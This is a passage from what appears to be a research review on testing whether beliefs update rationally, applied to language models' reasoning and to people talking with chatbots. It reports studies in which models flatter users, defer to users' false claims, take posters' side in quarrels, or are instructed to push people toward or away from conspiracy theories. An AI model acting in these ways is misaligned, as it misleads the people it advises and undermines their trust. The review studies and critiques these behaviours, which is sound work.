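If the priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the reading errors have one of 0.08, a true slope of 0.10 is measured as (0.00625 − 0.0064)/0.0689, or about zero. The table gives the measured slope for other error sizes.

| True slope | Errors of 0.04 | Errors of 0.08 | Errors of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
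| 0 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| 0.10 | +0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| 0.25 | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.02 |

More data only makes researchers more confident in the wrong answer. With errors of 0.08, a study of perfectly rational users has an 80% chance of wrongly finding significant overreaction after about 460 updates. Errors with a mean of zero don't bias mean drift because they average out, but they raise the number of updates needed to detect a drift of 0.02 from 440 to about 690.

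Augenblick and Rabin had already shown that noise also increases excess movement, by $2\sigma^2$ per step. At $\sigma = 0.08$, this adds 0.0128, which is nearly all of the 0.0137 they found among the geopolitical forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin rejected noise as the explanation. Errors have to shrink near 0% and 100%, so an average of 0.08 would require errors of about 0.13 at 50%, which seemed too large for people reporting their own opinions. A language model that guesses a user's confidence from a transcript could easily be that far off.

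Augenblick and Rabin add that some noise may reflect real changes in belief. If a person's confidence varies at random from one hour to the next, their beliefs do violate the martingale property, and a researcher shouldn't correct for that variation. Asking the same question twice within a few minutes would help separate typing errors from slower changes of mood. Augenblick and colleagues also found, in an experiment where the right answers were known, that people make too much of weak evidence, so a negative score isn't necessarily a measurement problem.

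### Correcting the slope

Akke and colleagues remove the bias by using the reading before the prior. The corrected score is

$$\tilde M = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

The error in the earlier reading $b_{t-1}$ doesn't appear in either later reading, so it doesn't correlate with the change between them. The method sorts users by what they said last time instead of by what they say now. For excess movement, Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from consecutive changes. Two neighbouring changes share one reading, whose error raises one change and lowers the other, so noise makes them negatively correlated. They use the size of that correlation to work out how much to subtract. This second correction can subtract too much, because a person whose beliefs really do swing back and forth produces the same negative correlation.

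The researchers tested both corrections on a simulated agent that searched for a hidden target and updated perfectly by Bayes' rule. After they added noise to its beliefs, the agent's Martingale Score was −0.035 before correction and +0.002 after, well within the margin of error around zero. Correction changed its excess movement from +0.024 to −0.001. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, had found the bias in the original methods while searching for bugs, although the fix it proposed was incomplete.

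Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected statistics to five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of experiments to find, for example, the best ligand, solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each option being part of the best combination.

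All five models overreacted to the results, whether the prompt named the chemicals, replaced the names with generic labels, or disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and trees. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices instead of their reasoning showed the same pattern.

The models also kept choosing experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, although 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploring. Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness". A model explored more when they removed the list and let it learn about the results only through a statistical tool.

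The correction makes it unlikely that independent noise alone caused the apparent overreaction, but overconfidence might have contributed. The extracted probabilities poorly matched how good the options really were, and Akke and colleagues suspect that the models, the judge or both were overconfident. A model with overconfident priors would score below zero even if it weighed each result correctly, as would overconfident users of an honest assistant.

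### When the correction fails

The correction requires three readings, so it can't be used on a study that asks users for one probability before a conversation and one afterwards. Researchers could ask for the prior twice, perhaps in different words and a few minutes apart, and use the first answer in place of $b_{t-1}$. This makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With reading errors of 0.08, detecting a slope of 0.10 would take about 510 updates, compared with 280 without noise.

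The correction also requires each error to be independent of the others, but people's memory of their earlier answers can link the errors. Suppose a user's beliefs have the martingale property, but each new rating moves only halfway from their previous answer to what they now believe. The rest of the change shows up in later answers, so the user's beliefs seem to keep drifting in the same direction. With the standard deviations used above, such users can have a corrected score of about +0.02, which looks like slight entrenchment.

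A judge that reads transcripts may repeat its mistakes from one reading to the next. If half of each error of 0.08 carries over, a rational user's corrected score is about −0.02. That is closer to zero than the uncorrected score of −0.09 for independent errors, but it would still be statistically significant in a large study.

The study by He and colleagues probably contains errors that last even longer. Readings from its main judge, GPT-4o, had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other judges, including two people. If two judges err equally and independently, a correlation of 0.75 means that a quarter of the variation in their readings is noise. If that noise were also independent from one step to the next, a measured score of +0.05 would imply a true slope of +0.40 per reasoning step, which is hard to believe. More likely, GPT-4o misreads a model's position in a similar way throughout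 a conversation. A constant error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next, so it shrinks the score without changing its sign. Independent noise can't explain the study's positive scores, because it pushes scores down.

A judge's errors can't average zero when a user's belief is near 0% or 100%. If a user is 99% certain, the judge can underestimate that confidence by a lot but overestimate it by at most one percentage point. The corrected scores stayed close to zero when Akke and colleagues repeated their simulation with most beliefs near the extremes. But users in a delusional spiral often hold beliefs this extreme, and a judge's errors about them may not resemble the simulated noise.

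### Rounding and a survey about wages

People also round their answers, which has no consistent effect on the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction. In Augenblick and Rabin's main simulation, rounding to the nearest 1%, 2% or 5% changed the ratio by at most 0.2%, while rounding to the nearest 10% raised it by 9.4%. With other signal strengths, rounding to the nearest 5% changed it by between −1.4% and +5%. An excess of a few per cent among users who answer in round numbers is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

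The excess can be much larger. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked Americans about the best wage offer they might receive in the next four months. Respondents divided 100% probability among six wage ranges, and did so again in later surveys. Among 2,456 people, movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty, compared with 120% for the geopolitical forecasters. With the six ranges merged into two, movement was 566% of the reduction.

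Brown and Chan simulated how large the reporting errors would have to be for noise to explain this. The average respondent would have to misreport their first set of probabilities by a total of 116 percentage points, for example by giving 12% to a range they thought 70% likely and spreading the other 58 points over the rest. A somewhat smaller average error would be enough if some people made much larger errors than others. Errors in the final answer average out of excess movement if their mean is zero, so only errors in the first answer matter here. This helped because the survey built the ranges around each person's latest estimate, so Brown and Chan had to fit a curve to the later answers to make them comparable.

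Much of the movement came from people who had ruled out wage ranges too soon. In 22% to 37% of the updates, depending on what counts as likely, respondents came to consider a wage range likely after giving it no chance. One person put the chance of an offer above $33,000 at 0%, then in the next survey put the chance of an offer above $36,000 at 90%. Brown and Chan acknowledge that wrong priors like these could produce excess movement even if people didn't overreact to what they learned.

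## What has the test shown about language models' own beliefs?

He and colleagues designed the Martingale Score to study how language models reason, so it measures the models' beliefs, not their users'. Users may correct for a fault in a model's beliefs and avoid being misled, and a model with sound beliefs can still tell people what they want to hear. The results are still relevant to people who read a model's reasoning. If the model becomes more confident in its first guess simply by reasoning for longer, these readers may also become more confident without evidence to justify it.

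A model's "belief" here is a probability that it states or that someone infers from its output. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the word is useful. They inferred a single number from a model's answers, treated it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. The number did predict the responses of highly capable models.

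### Entrenchment in step-by-step reasoning

He and colleagues tested six models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two from DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick). The questions came from three domains:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, about events that took place after the models' training data ended
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views they hold strongly and invite others to change their minds
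- submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, which the model had to accept or reject after reading the abstract, the reviews and the replies to them

The models reasoned either by chain of thought, writing out their reasoning step by step, or by debate, in which two copies of the same model argued opposite sides. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a question. One prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief, another told it to consider that it might be wrong, and a third condition had no system prompt. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step.

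With chain of thought, the Martingale Score was positive in 51 of 54 settings, which suggests entrenchment. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting and 0.103 in ChangeMyView. The table gives rounded averages of the scores that He and colleagues published, each across 18 settings.

| | Chain of thought: average | Positive scores | Debate: average | Positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | +0.04 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | 6 of 18 |
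| ChangeMyView | +0.10 | 18 of 18 | +0.07 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | +0.06 | 15 of 18 | +0.14 | 18 of 18 |

These scores are per reasoning step, so their effect can compound. At a score of 0.10, a gap of 20 points between two beliefs would grow to about 32 points after five steps if the slope stayed the same.

He and colleagues report a higher average of 0.086 for chain of thought in paper review, but their published scores give that average only if the three negative scores are counted as positive. All three came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. One possible explanation is that the models argued for the same verdict on most papers. Beliefs that converge on one verdict give a negative slope, as happened with customers of the shop whose chatbot moved everyone toward 90%.

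The system prompt made little difference overall. Scores averaged 0.082 with the instruction to argue for the existing belief, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with the instruction to be critical. DeepSeek R1 showed the least entrenchment, and its chain-of-thought scores in ChangeMyView were about half the other models' average. He and colleagues also conclude from a regression that debate reduces entrenchment. Their published scores support this in forecasting and ChangeMyView, but debate scored more than twice as high as chain of thought in paper review.

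### The link to accuracy

Where outcomes were available, He et al. compared the Martingale Score with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. In forecasting, settings with a Martingale Score further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04.

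The paper describes the link between higher Martingale Scores and less accurate forecasts as causal, but its evidence is a comparison between settings, with statistical controls for the domain, model, prompt and reasoning method. An instruction to ignore counterarguments, for example, could raise the score and separately make the forecasts less accurate.

The link might also depend on these models' forecasts being barely better than chance. If a model gives 60% to events that happen half the time, its Brier score on them is 0.26, and raising the forecast to 70% worsens the score to 0.29. Models that forecast barely better than chance will usually lose accuracy by moving further from 50%. A model with informative but underconfident forecasts would gain accuracy from the same movement, as the underconfident users of an honest assistant did.

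In paper review, He and colleagues found no such link. They suggest that acceptance decisions are a noisy standard. When two committees at another conference, NeurIPS, judged the same papers independently in 2021, their decisions correlated at only 0.58. That noise could have hidden a real link, but the Martingale Score may also not track the quality of reasoning about papers. ChangeMyView has no right answers to check against, so nobody knows whether its chain-of-thought scores, the highest of any domain, indicate worse judgment.

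### What the judge measured

The judging method raises another doubt about the positive scores. GPT-4o, the judge, saw all the reasoning steps at once and gave a probability for each in a single response. It was told to base each probability only on the current and earlier steps, but it may not have been able to ignore how the reasoning ended.

Hindsight of this kind produces a positive score. Suppose a model's beliefs have the martingale property, but the judge sets each probability a fifth of the way toward the final belief. When the reasoning is about to make the model more confident, the judge's earlier reading will already be slightly too high, and when it is about to make the model less confident, the reading will be slightly too low. High readings will therefore tend to come before rises. If the leak is $\lambda$, the score for a perfectly rational model is about

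$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\text{Var}(\Delta b)}{\text{Var}(b)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.15^2}{0.25^2} \approx 0.06$$

with the same standard deviations as before, 0.15 for updates and 0.25 for priors. That is larger than the average in forecasting and more than half the average in ChangeMyView.

Agreement between judges can't rule this out. The other language models, and the two people who rated 20 and 18 of the problems, did the same task as GPT-4o, so they could have made the same mistake. A better check would be to use a new judge for each point in the reasoning and show that judge only the steps up to that point.

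The judge, GPT-4o, was also told to give its own belief "as an independent third-party observer", not to estimate what the other model believes. The first blank comes before any reasoning, so it records GPT-4o's initial view of the question. The scores therefore describe how GPT-4o's opinion changes as it reads another model's argument. This makes the study slightly more relevant to influence on readers than it first appears, though the reader was GPT-4o and it had already read the ending.

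### The GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. He et al. had tested this version before its withdrawal. With chain of thought and no system prompt, it scored 0.070 in ChangeMyView, and the version that replaced it scored 0.067. When instructed to argue for its existing belief, the withdrawn version scored 0.139 and the replacement 0.146. In forecasting without a system prompt, the withdrawn version scored 0.016 and the replacement 0.002.

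The researchers used different prompts for the two versions, so these small differences mean little. But a version well known for sycophancy did not have an unusual Martingale Score, probably because the experiment had no user for the model to please. A model could constantly flatter users and still reason normally when no user is present. He et al. list the study of sycophancy as a possible next use of their score.

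### Separating sycophancy from learning

To detect sycophancy in a model's beliefs, researchers have to give the model a user's opinion and measure how far its beliefs move. Some movement may be reasonable, because people often know things that a model doesn't. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates reasonable movement from sycophancy by asking each question in three versions. The first gives the model some evidence and asks for a probability. The second adds that a named stranger believes a particular outcome will occur. The third replaces the stranger's name with "I", making the opinion the user's. The movement from the first version to the second shows how the model treats anybody's opinion, and any further movement in the third is sycophantic.

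They applied this to predictions of how a conversation would end, moral judgments, and judgments of what is acceptable in different cultures. None of these requires a known right answer. Their first metric is the change in log odds, which makes changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes near 50%. The table shows how far each average change would move a belief of 50%.

| Model | After a stranger's opinion | After the user's opinion |
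|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

All six models moved significantly further toward the user's opinion than toward a stranger's. But sycophancy looks less serious when the stranger is used as a control. GPT-4o mini moved ten points toward the user's opinion, and eight of those came from its response to any opinion at all. A test without the stranger would have counted all ten as sycophancy.

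The control can overstate or understate sycophancy. A user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does, which would justify giving the user's opinion some extra weight. But Atwell and colleagues point out that a model may take a stranger's opinion as a hint about what the user thinks, in which case part of its shift toward the stranger's opinion is also sycophancy.

Newer models also give extra weight to users' claims. Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, adding a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and most often when it came from an expert or a reference work.

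The experiment also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. Some prompts said that the user would see the model's answer, and others said that only an independent grader would. The false claim had about the same effect either way, which suggests that the models gave the user's word too much weight as evidence and weren't merely trying to please the user.

### Errors against Bayes' rule

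Atwell and colleagues' second metric measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They ask the model for the probability of an outcome, then for the probability of the evidence if the outcome will happen and if it won't. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior the model should state. Suppose a model assigns an outcome a probability of 40%, and assigns the evidence a probability of 60% if the outcome will happen and 30% if it won't. Its posterior should be 0.24/0.42, or about 57%. If it outputs 75%, its error is about 18 percentage points.

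Even without any opinion in the prompt, the models' errors were typically between 20 and 45 points. Adding the user's opinion changed the overall error by no more than six points and sometimes reduced it. For example, if a model's estimate is 75% when it should be 57%, a user's encouragement increases the error, but if the estimate is 45%, the same encouragement brings it closer to 57%. Atwell and colleagues call the second case a compensatory distortion, since the model becomes more accurate by its own standards for a bad reason.

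The paper presents the split between these cases as a finding, but half of it follows from arithmetic. In the cases where the model was already above the Bayesian figure and the user's opinion pushed it higher, the error has to grow. The metric also compares every answer with a posterior based only on the original evidence, so a model that reasonably gave an informed user's opinion some weight would receive a larger error unless it had started too low.

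### Training models to update better

Atwell and colleagues also used their metric to train the model Llama 3.2 1B. In one method, BayesSFT, they took 600 answers in which the model had come closest to Bayes' rule and trained it to give the same probabilities whether the prompt contained no opinion, a stranger's opinion or the user's. In the other, BayesDPO, they trained the model to prefer whichever of two answers was closer to Bayes' rule.

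Both methods reduced the error and the extra movement toward the user, which fell from 1.16 in log odds to 0.12 with BayesSFT and 0.41 with BayesDPO. But BayesSFT narrowed the gap between users and strangers partly by making the model defer to both. Strangers' opinions had almost no effect before the training and moved the model by 0.66 afterward. When the researchers asked each question five times instead of once, BayesSFT increased the total movement toward the user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced the total movement whether they asked once or five times.

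Shapira and colleagues found that simpler remedies had the opposite side effect. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less willing to accept the same claim from a reliable source. The models differed from each other in a similar way. Across questions where the claim was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the claim came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the good corrections. If a measure of sycophancy leaves out how a model responds to sound evidence, a stubborn model will score well on it.

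### Models that read their own answers

Other studies read probabilities directly from the model instead of using a judge, and test whether its predictions stay stable as it generates more text. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes had models continue sequences of simple random data, such as coin flips. A Bayesian learns nothing about a coin by imagining its next few flips, so the average prediction for later flips should match the prediction for the first. The models' predictions drifted, and Falck and colleagues concluded that language models don't, in general, learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

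Kim and colleagues tested whether this also happens with ordinary questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and recorded the probability of each option every time. The model's own answers gave it no new information, so the probabilities, averaged over many runs, should have stayed constant. Instead, they drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled.

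On a test of common sense, the answer the model settled on was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered the question once in the usual way. Kim and colleagues then generated five separate answers first and included them in the prompt, which reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%.

They also trained models so that the first prediction would match the later ones. This removed most of the drift but didn't consistently improve calibration. With training and one separate answer in the prompt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 25 points to 12 on one set of questions but rose from 13 to 19 on another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration, since a model's predictions can be stable and wrong.

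### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

A model can also respond to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured both direction and amount in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. In one example, a model reads a text about literature and assigns probabilities to William Shakespeare and Jane Austen being the writer's favourite author. The evidence is a sentence saying that the writer prefers social observers. They calculated how much more likely the model considered this sentence after a mention of Austen than after a mention of Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds of Austen against Shakespeare should change by the same factor once the sentence appears.

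The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual changes, both expressed as logarithms. It was positive for every model and rose with size, for example from 0.66 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. These models had completed only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters.

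A model can have a high coefficient and still update by the wrong amount. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the actual changes averaged 46% of the expected ones. At that rate, evidence that should raise a belief from 50% to 80% would raise it only to about 65%. A model that always moved half as far as it should, in log odds, would have a perfect coefficient of 1, but it would violate the martingale property in the same way as Augenblick and Rabin's person who gives each signal half weight.

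The coefficient also requires an estimate of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. This is hard to estimate for an argument about somebody's marriage, but easier in games, where the rules help determine it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the coefficient to games and applies it to both the beliefs that models state and those inferred from their internal activity.

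### Debates and simulated users

Models can behave differently when someone argues with them. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked models for their chance of winning as a debate went on. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% in the first round to 83.3% in the last. This is a mistake regardless of who deserved to win, because the two debaters' chances must add up to 100%, so their average should stay at 50%. Even when models debated a copy of themselves and were told their chance of winning was 50%, their confidence rose to 57.1% by the end.

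This is mean drift toward a named side, the debater's own. The Martingale Score could miss it, just as it misses steering that moves everyone equally. The near-zero scores that He and colleagues reported for debates about forecasts therefore don't show that the debaters' own beliefs were sound, especially since those scores came from an outside judge.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters in conversations with simulated users, and compared the models' beliefs with a Bayesian answer where the researchers could calculate one. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicted the next flip. Smaller models often updated too little, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. Imran and colleagues had found only updates that were too small, but the models in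 *BayesBench* had been further trained to follow instructions, and Samanta and colleagues cite evidence that such training makes models overconfident. The five models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* also overreacted to new data, so entrenchment isn't a general trait of language models.

Another of their tasks comes closer to testing for sycophancy. It used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one condition, a model read the facts in order, with only neutral acknowledgments between them. In the other, it advised a simulated user who played the poster and revealed the same facts in conversation. As the facts came in, Samanta and colleagues recorded the model's probability that the poster was at fault.

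Models gave the poster more benefit of the doubt in conversation than when they only read the facts. The difference was largest early on, when the facts were ambiguous. As clearer evidence arrived, it shrank in larger models but tended to persist in smaller ones. Whether the simulated poster was neutral, apologetic or defensive made no clear difference to the final verdict, but models offered apologetic posters more reassurance and defensive ones more sympathy against the other person.

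Checking only the final verdicts would have hidden much of this bias. The conversations made models less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster wasn't, so the average error hardly changed for most models. Comparing the conversations with passive reading reveals the bias without anyone having to decide who was right, because the facts are the same in both conditions. The comparison assumes that the simulated user added nothing relevant when rewriting the facts as messages.

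Conversation also made the models' judgments worse when there was no obvious side to take. In a medical task, simulated patients described their symptoms accurately and the models judged how urgent each case was. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower after a conversation than after passive reading. Flattery probably doesn't explain this drop, so the fact that a model's beliefs get worse during a conversation is not enough to identify sycophancy.

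Language models with assigned personalities played the people in these conversations. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark that tracks opinions over several sessions, mixes dialogues written by people with synthetic ones, and acknowledges that these don't capture how unpredictable real users are. *BayesBench* also measured only the adviser's beliefs. A model's excess sympathy could persuade a real poster that they had done nothing wrong, or the poster might discount it as what chatbots always say.

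## What do experiments on people talking to AI show?

An old puzzle about persuasion complicates experiments with real people. When listeners know which way a speaker will argue, their beliefs shouldn't, on average, shift that way, because the speaker would have made the case whether or not it was right. Yet people's beliefs do shift that way. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) states the puzzle as two theorems about a sender, who knows whether some news is good or bad, and a receiver, who decides how far to support the sender.

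The first theorem is conservation of expected evidence, applied to a receiver who understands how the sender chooses messages. The second says that no message can persuade the receiver if the sender always wants more support and can say anything without penalty. If a message could persuade the receiver, the sender would always send it, so it would carry no information. The chatbot instructed to praise every business idea is such a sender.

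Little describes five changes to these assumptions that make it possible to persuade even a perfectly rational receiver:

- Some messages are costly, and less so for a sender with good news.
- The sender and the receiver partly want the same thing.
- The receiver can check what the sender says, so nobody can fake good news.
- The sender wants a reputation for competence or honesty.
- The sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing messages, like the prosecutor who had to report whatever he found.

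The second and third probably explain much of why people listen to chatbots, since a chatbot's makers usually want it to be useful and users can look up what it tells them. But all five explain only why a single message can work. The average belief across possible messages still equals the prior. Suppose a buyer is 60% confident that a phone's battery lasts two days, and the seller can either publish a lab test or say nothing. Sellers of good phones publish, which raises the buyer's confidence to 100%. If a seller says nothing, the buyer infers that the phone is bad and their confidence falls to zero, so the average is still 60%.

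Little therefore needs another explanation for partisan news channels, which seem to shift their viewers' beliefs on average and for a long time. One possibility is selection neglect, where viewers know that a channel is slanted but don't fully allow for the stories it leaves out. Little cites direct evidence of this among heavy Fox News viewers. Another possibility is that viewers don't know about the slant, which may be why slanted local news seems especially influential. Some people may also take whatever they hear at face value, though Little doubts that this matters much in election campaigns, where everyone knows that politicians want votes.

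People can take a speaker's aim into account in at least some settings. If a speaker who wants to win offers only a weak argument, the listener should suspect that there is no better one, so weak evidence for a claim can lower belief in it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A model of a listener who reasons about the speaker's goals explained the results better than competing models did. These listeners were doing roughly what Demski recommends for clever arguers. Most experiments with AI make it much harder to adjust for the speaker's aim, because participants don't know that the AI has been assigned a side.

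### Guessing a rule

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths tested their account of sycophancy on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and then GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

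Every sequence was supposed to fit the true rule, so the AI could mislead people only by its choice of examples. For someone who guessed "increases by two", a confirming AI might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. A third AI used a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of what the participant had said. A fourth had no instructions about how to choose examples.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
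|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The impartial AI caused by far the largest drift, lowering its users' average confidence by 57 points, and those users found the rule five times as often as people who talked to the ordinary chatbot. Their average confidence must have started at 57 or more, and most people's first rule was probably too narrow. The AI that moved people's confidence least had the users who did worst, so judging the four AIs by how little they moved confidence would have ranked that one first.

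Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot behaves like one instructed to confirm. The two didn't differ significantly, but the equivalence test allowed a gap of up to 11.3 points in confidence, more than either chatbot's whole effect. The stronger evidence is that people became significantly more confident with the ordinary chatbot while hardly any found the rule.

These ratings aren't strictly belief trajectories, because participants could change their rule between rounds and rated whichever one they currently held. Someone who gives up "increases by two" at 80% and adopts "even numbers" at 40% counts as having lost 40 points, although their confidence in the second rule has probably risen. This makes it impossible to calculate the mean drift or the slope for a fixed claim. Asking everyone to rate the same short list of rules in each round would solve this. Dropout was also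 uneven, with the final rating missing for 16.1% of those who saw random sequences and 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on opinions that people already held, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

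The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so. The first result looks like the entrenchment that sycophancy should cause. But honest evidence also makes beliefs more extreme on average. A Bayesian at 50% who learns something useful might go to 80% or to 20%, and is further from the middle either way. In general, if the martingale property holds,

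$$\mathbb{E}\,|b_{t+1}-0.5| \;\ge\; |\,\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1}]-0.5\,| = |b_t-0.5|$$

because an average distance from the middle can't be smaller than the distance of the average. Extremity can therefore rise or stay level, but it can't be expected to fall. So if attitudes behaved like probabilities, the result that conflicts with the martingale property would be the effect of the disagreeable chatbots, which moderated people's views.

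To find out whether the sycophantic chatbots caused entrenchment, a researcher would need the ratings to see which way each person moved. If people who favoured gun control moved further toward it on average, and opponents moved further away, the slope would be positive. The researcher could use the control group to estimate how much of the slope came from noise in the ratings. But no amount of data would make the theorem apply fully to opinions about gun control, because they depend on values as well as on beliefs about what it would achieve, and the theorem covers only the beliefs.

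Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The result for sycophancy fits the idea that drift comes from users misjudging how an AI behaves. The result for the disagreeable chatbots fits less well, because they shifted the views of people who had noticed a bias. Those people may not have allowed enough for the bias, or the chatbots may have raised points they hadn't considered.

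The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts caused the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Selected true evidence was also enough to mislead people in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

### Personal quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 2,405 people about disputes in which they might have been at fault. In two experiments, participants imagined being one of the people in a dispute and read a reply that took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They then rated how right they had been, on a seven-point scale.

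People whose adviser took their side gave ratings 2.07 and 1.55 points higher in the imagined disputes and 1.03 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. But nobody gave a rating before the conversation, so we can't calculate mean drift or slope. Random assignment allows only a comparison between the two groups.

This comparison also can't isolate the effect of sycophancy, because neither adviser was impartial. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chats. One GPT-4o adviser had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. The gap of 1.03 points is therefore between people who heard they were right and people who heard they were wrong, and the critical adviser could have caused all of it. The sycophantic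 adviser was at least realistic, since it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

Most of these participants seem to have been naive users. They called the sycophantic adviser "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In the experiment that measured this relationship, the effect was stronger among people who saw their adviser as more objective. It made no significant difference whether participants thought an AI or a person had written the reply, but they couldn't tell from either label whose side the writer favored.

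Ordinary sycophancy may not always polarize people. In an experiment whose abstract Human Progress reprints, 1,500 people made choices in 30 different settings with advice from a language model. The model flattered them and gave them more reasons for the option they were leaning toward, but on average they still moved away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected this shift, though Conlon and Schwardmann's model allows for it. The experiment measured choices, not beliefs, but the same pattern in beliefs would give a negative Martingale Score despite the sycophancy.

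### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In other experiments, the AI argued for a fixed position. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

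This is a large mean drift in a direction that anyone could have predicted, but honest evidence should also lower belief in theories that are mostly false. The size of the drift therefore doesn't distinguish honest teaching from steering. A fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's factual claims and found almost all of them accurate, which counts in favour of honest teaching.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same AI could argue equally well on either side. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for it or against it. A version without safety guardrails raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well.

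Suppose that half of the participants talk to each version, and that each version moves people by 12 points regardless of their prior beliefs. If a researcher pools all the conversations, the rises and falls cancel and the mean drift is zero. The Martingale Score and excess movement are also zero, because the direction of the push doesn't depend on the prior. Like the brokerage's chatbot, an AI that pushes people in random directions passes all three tests. The effect appears only when the researcher codes each change by the side the AI was on.

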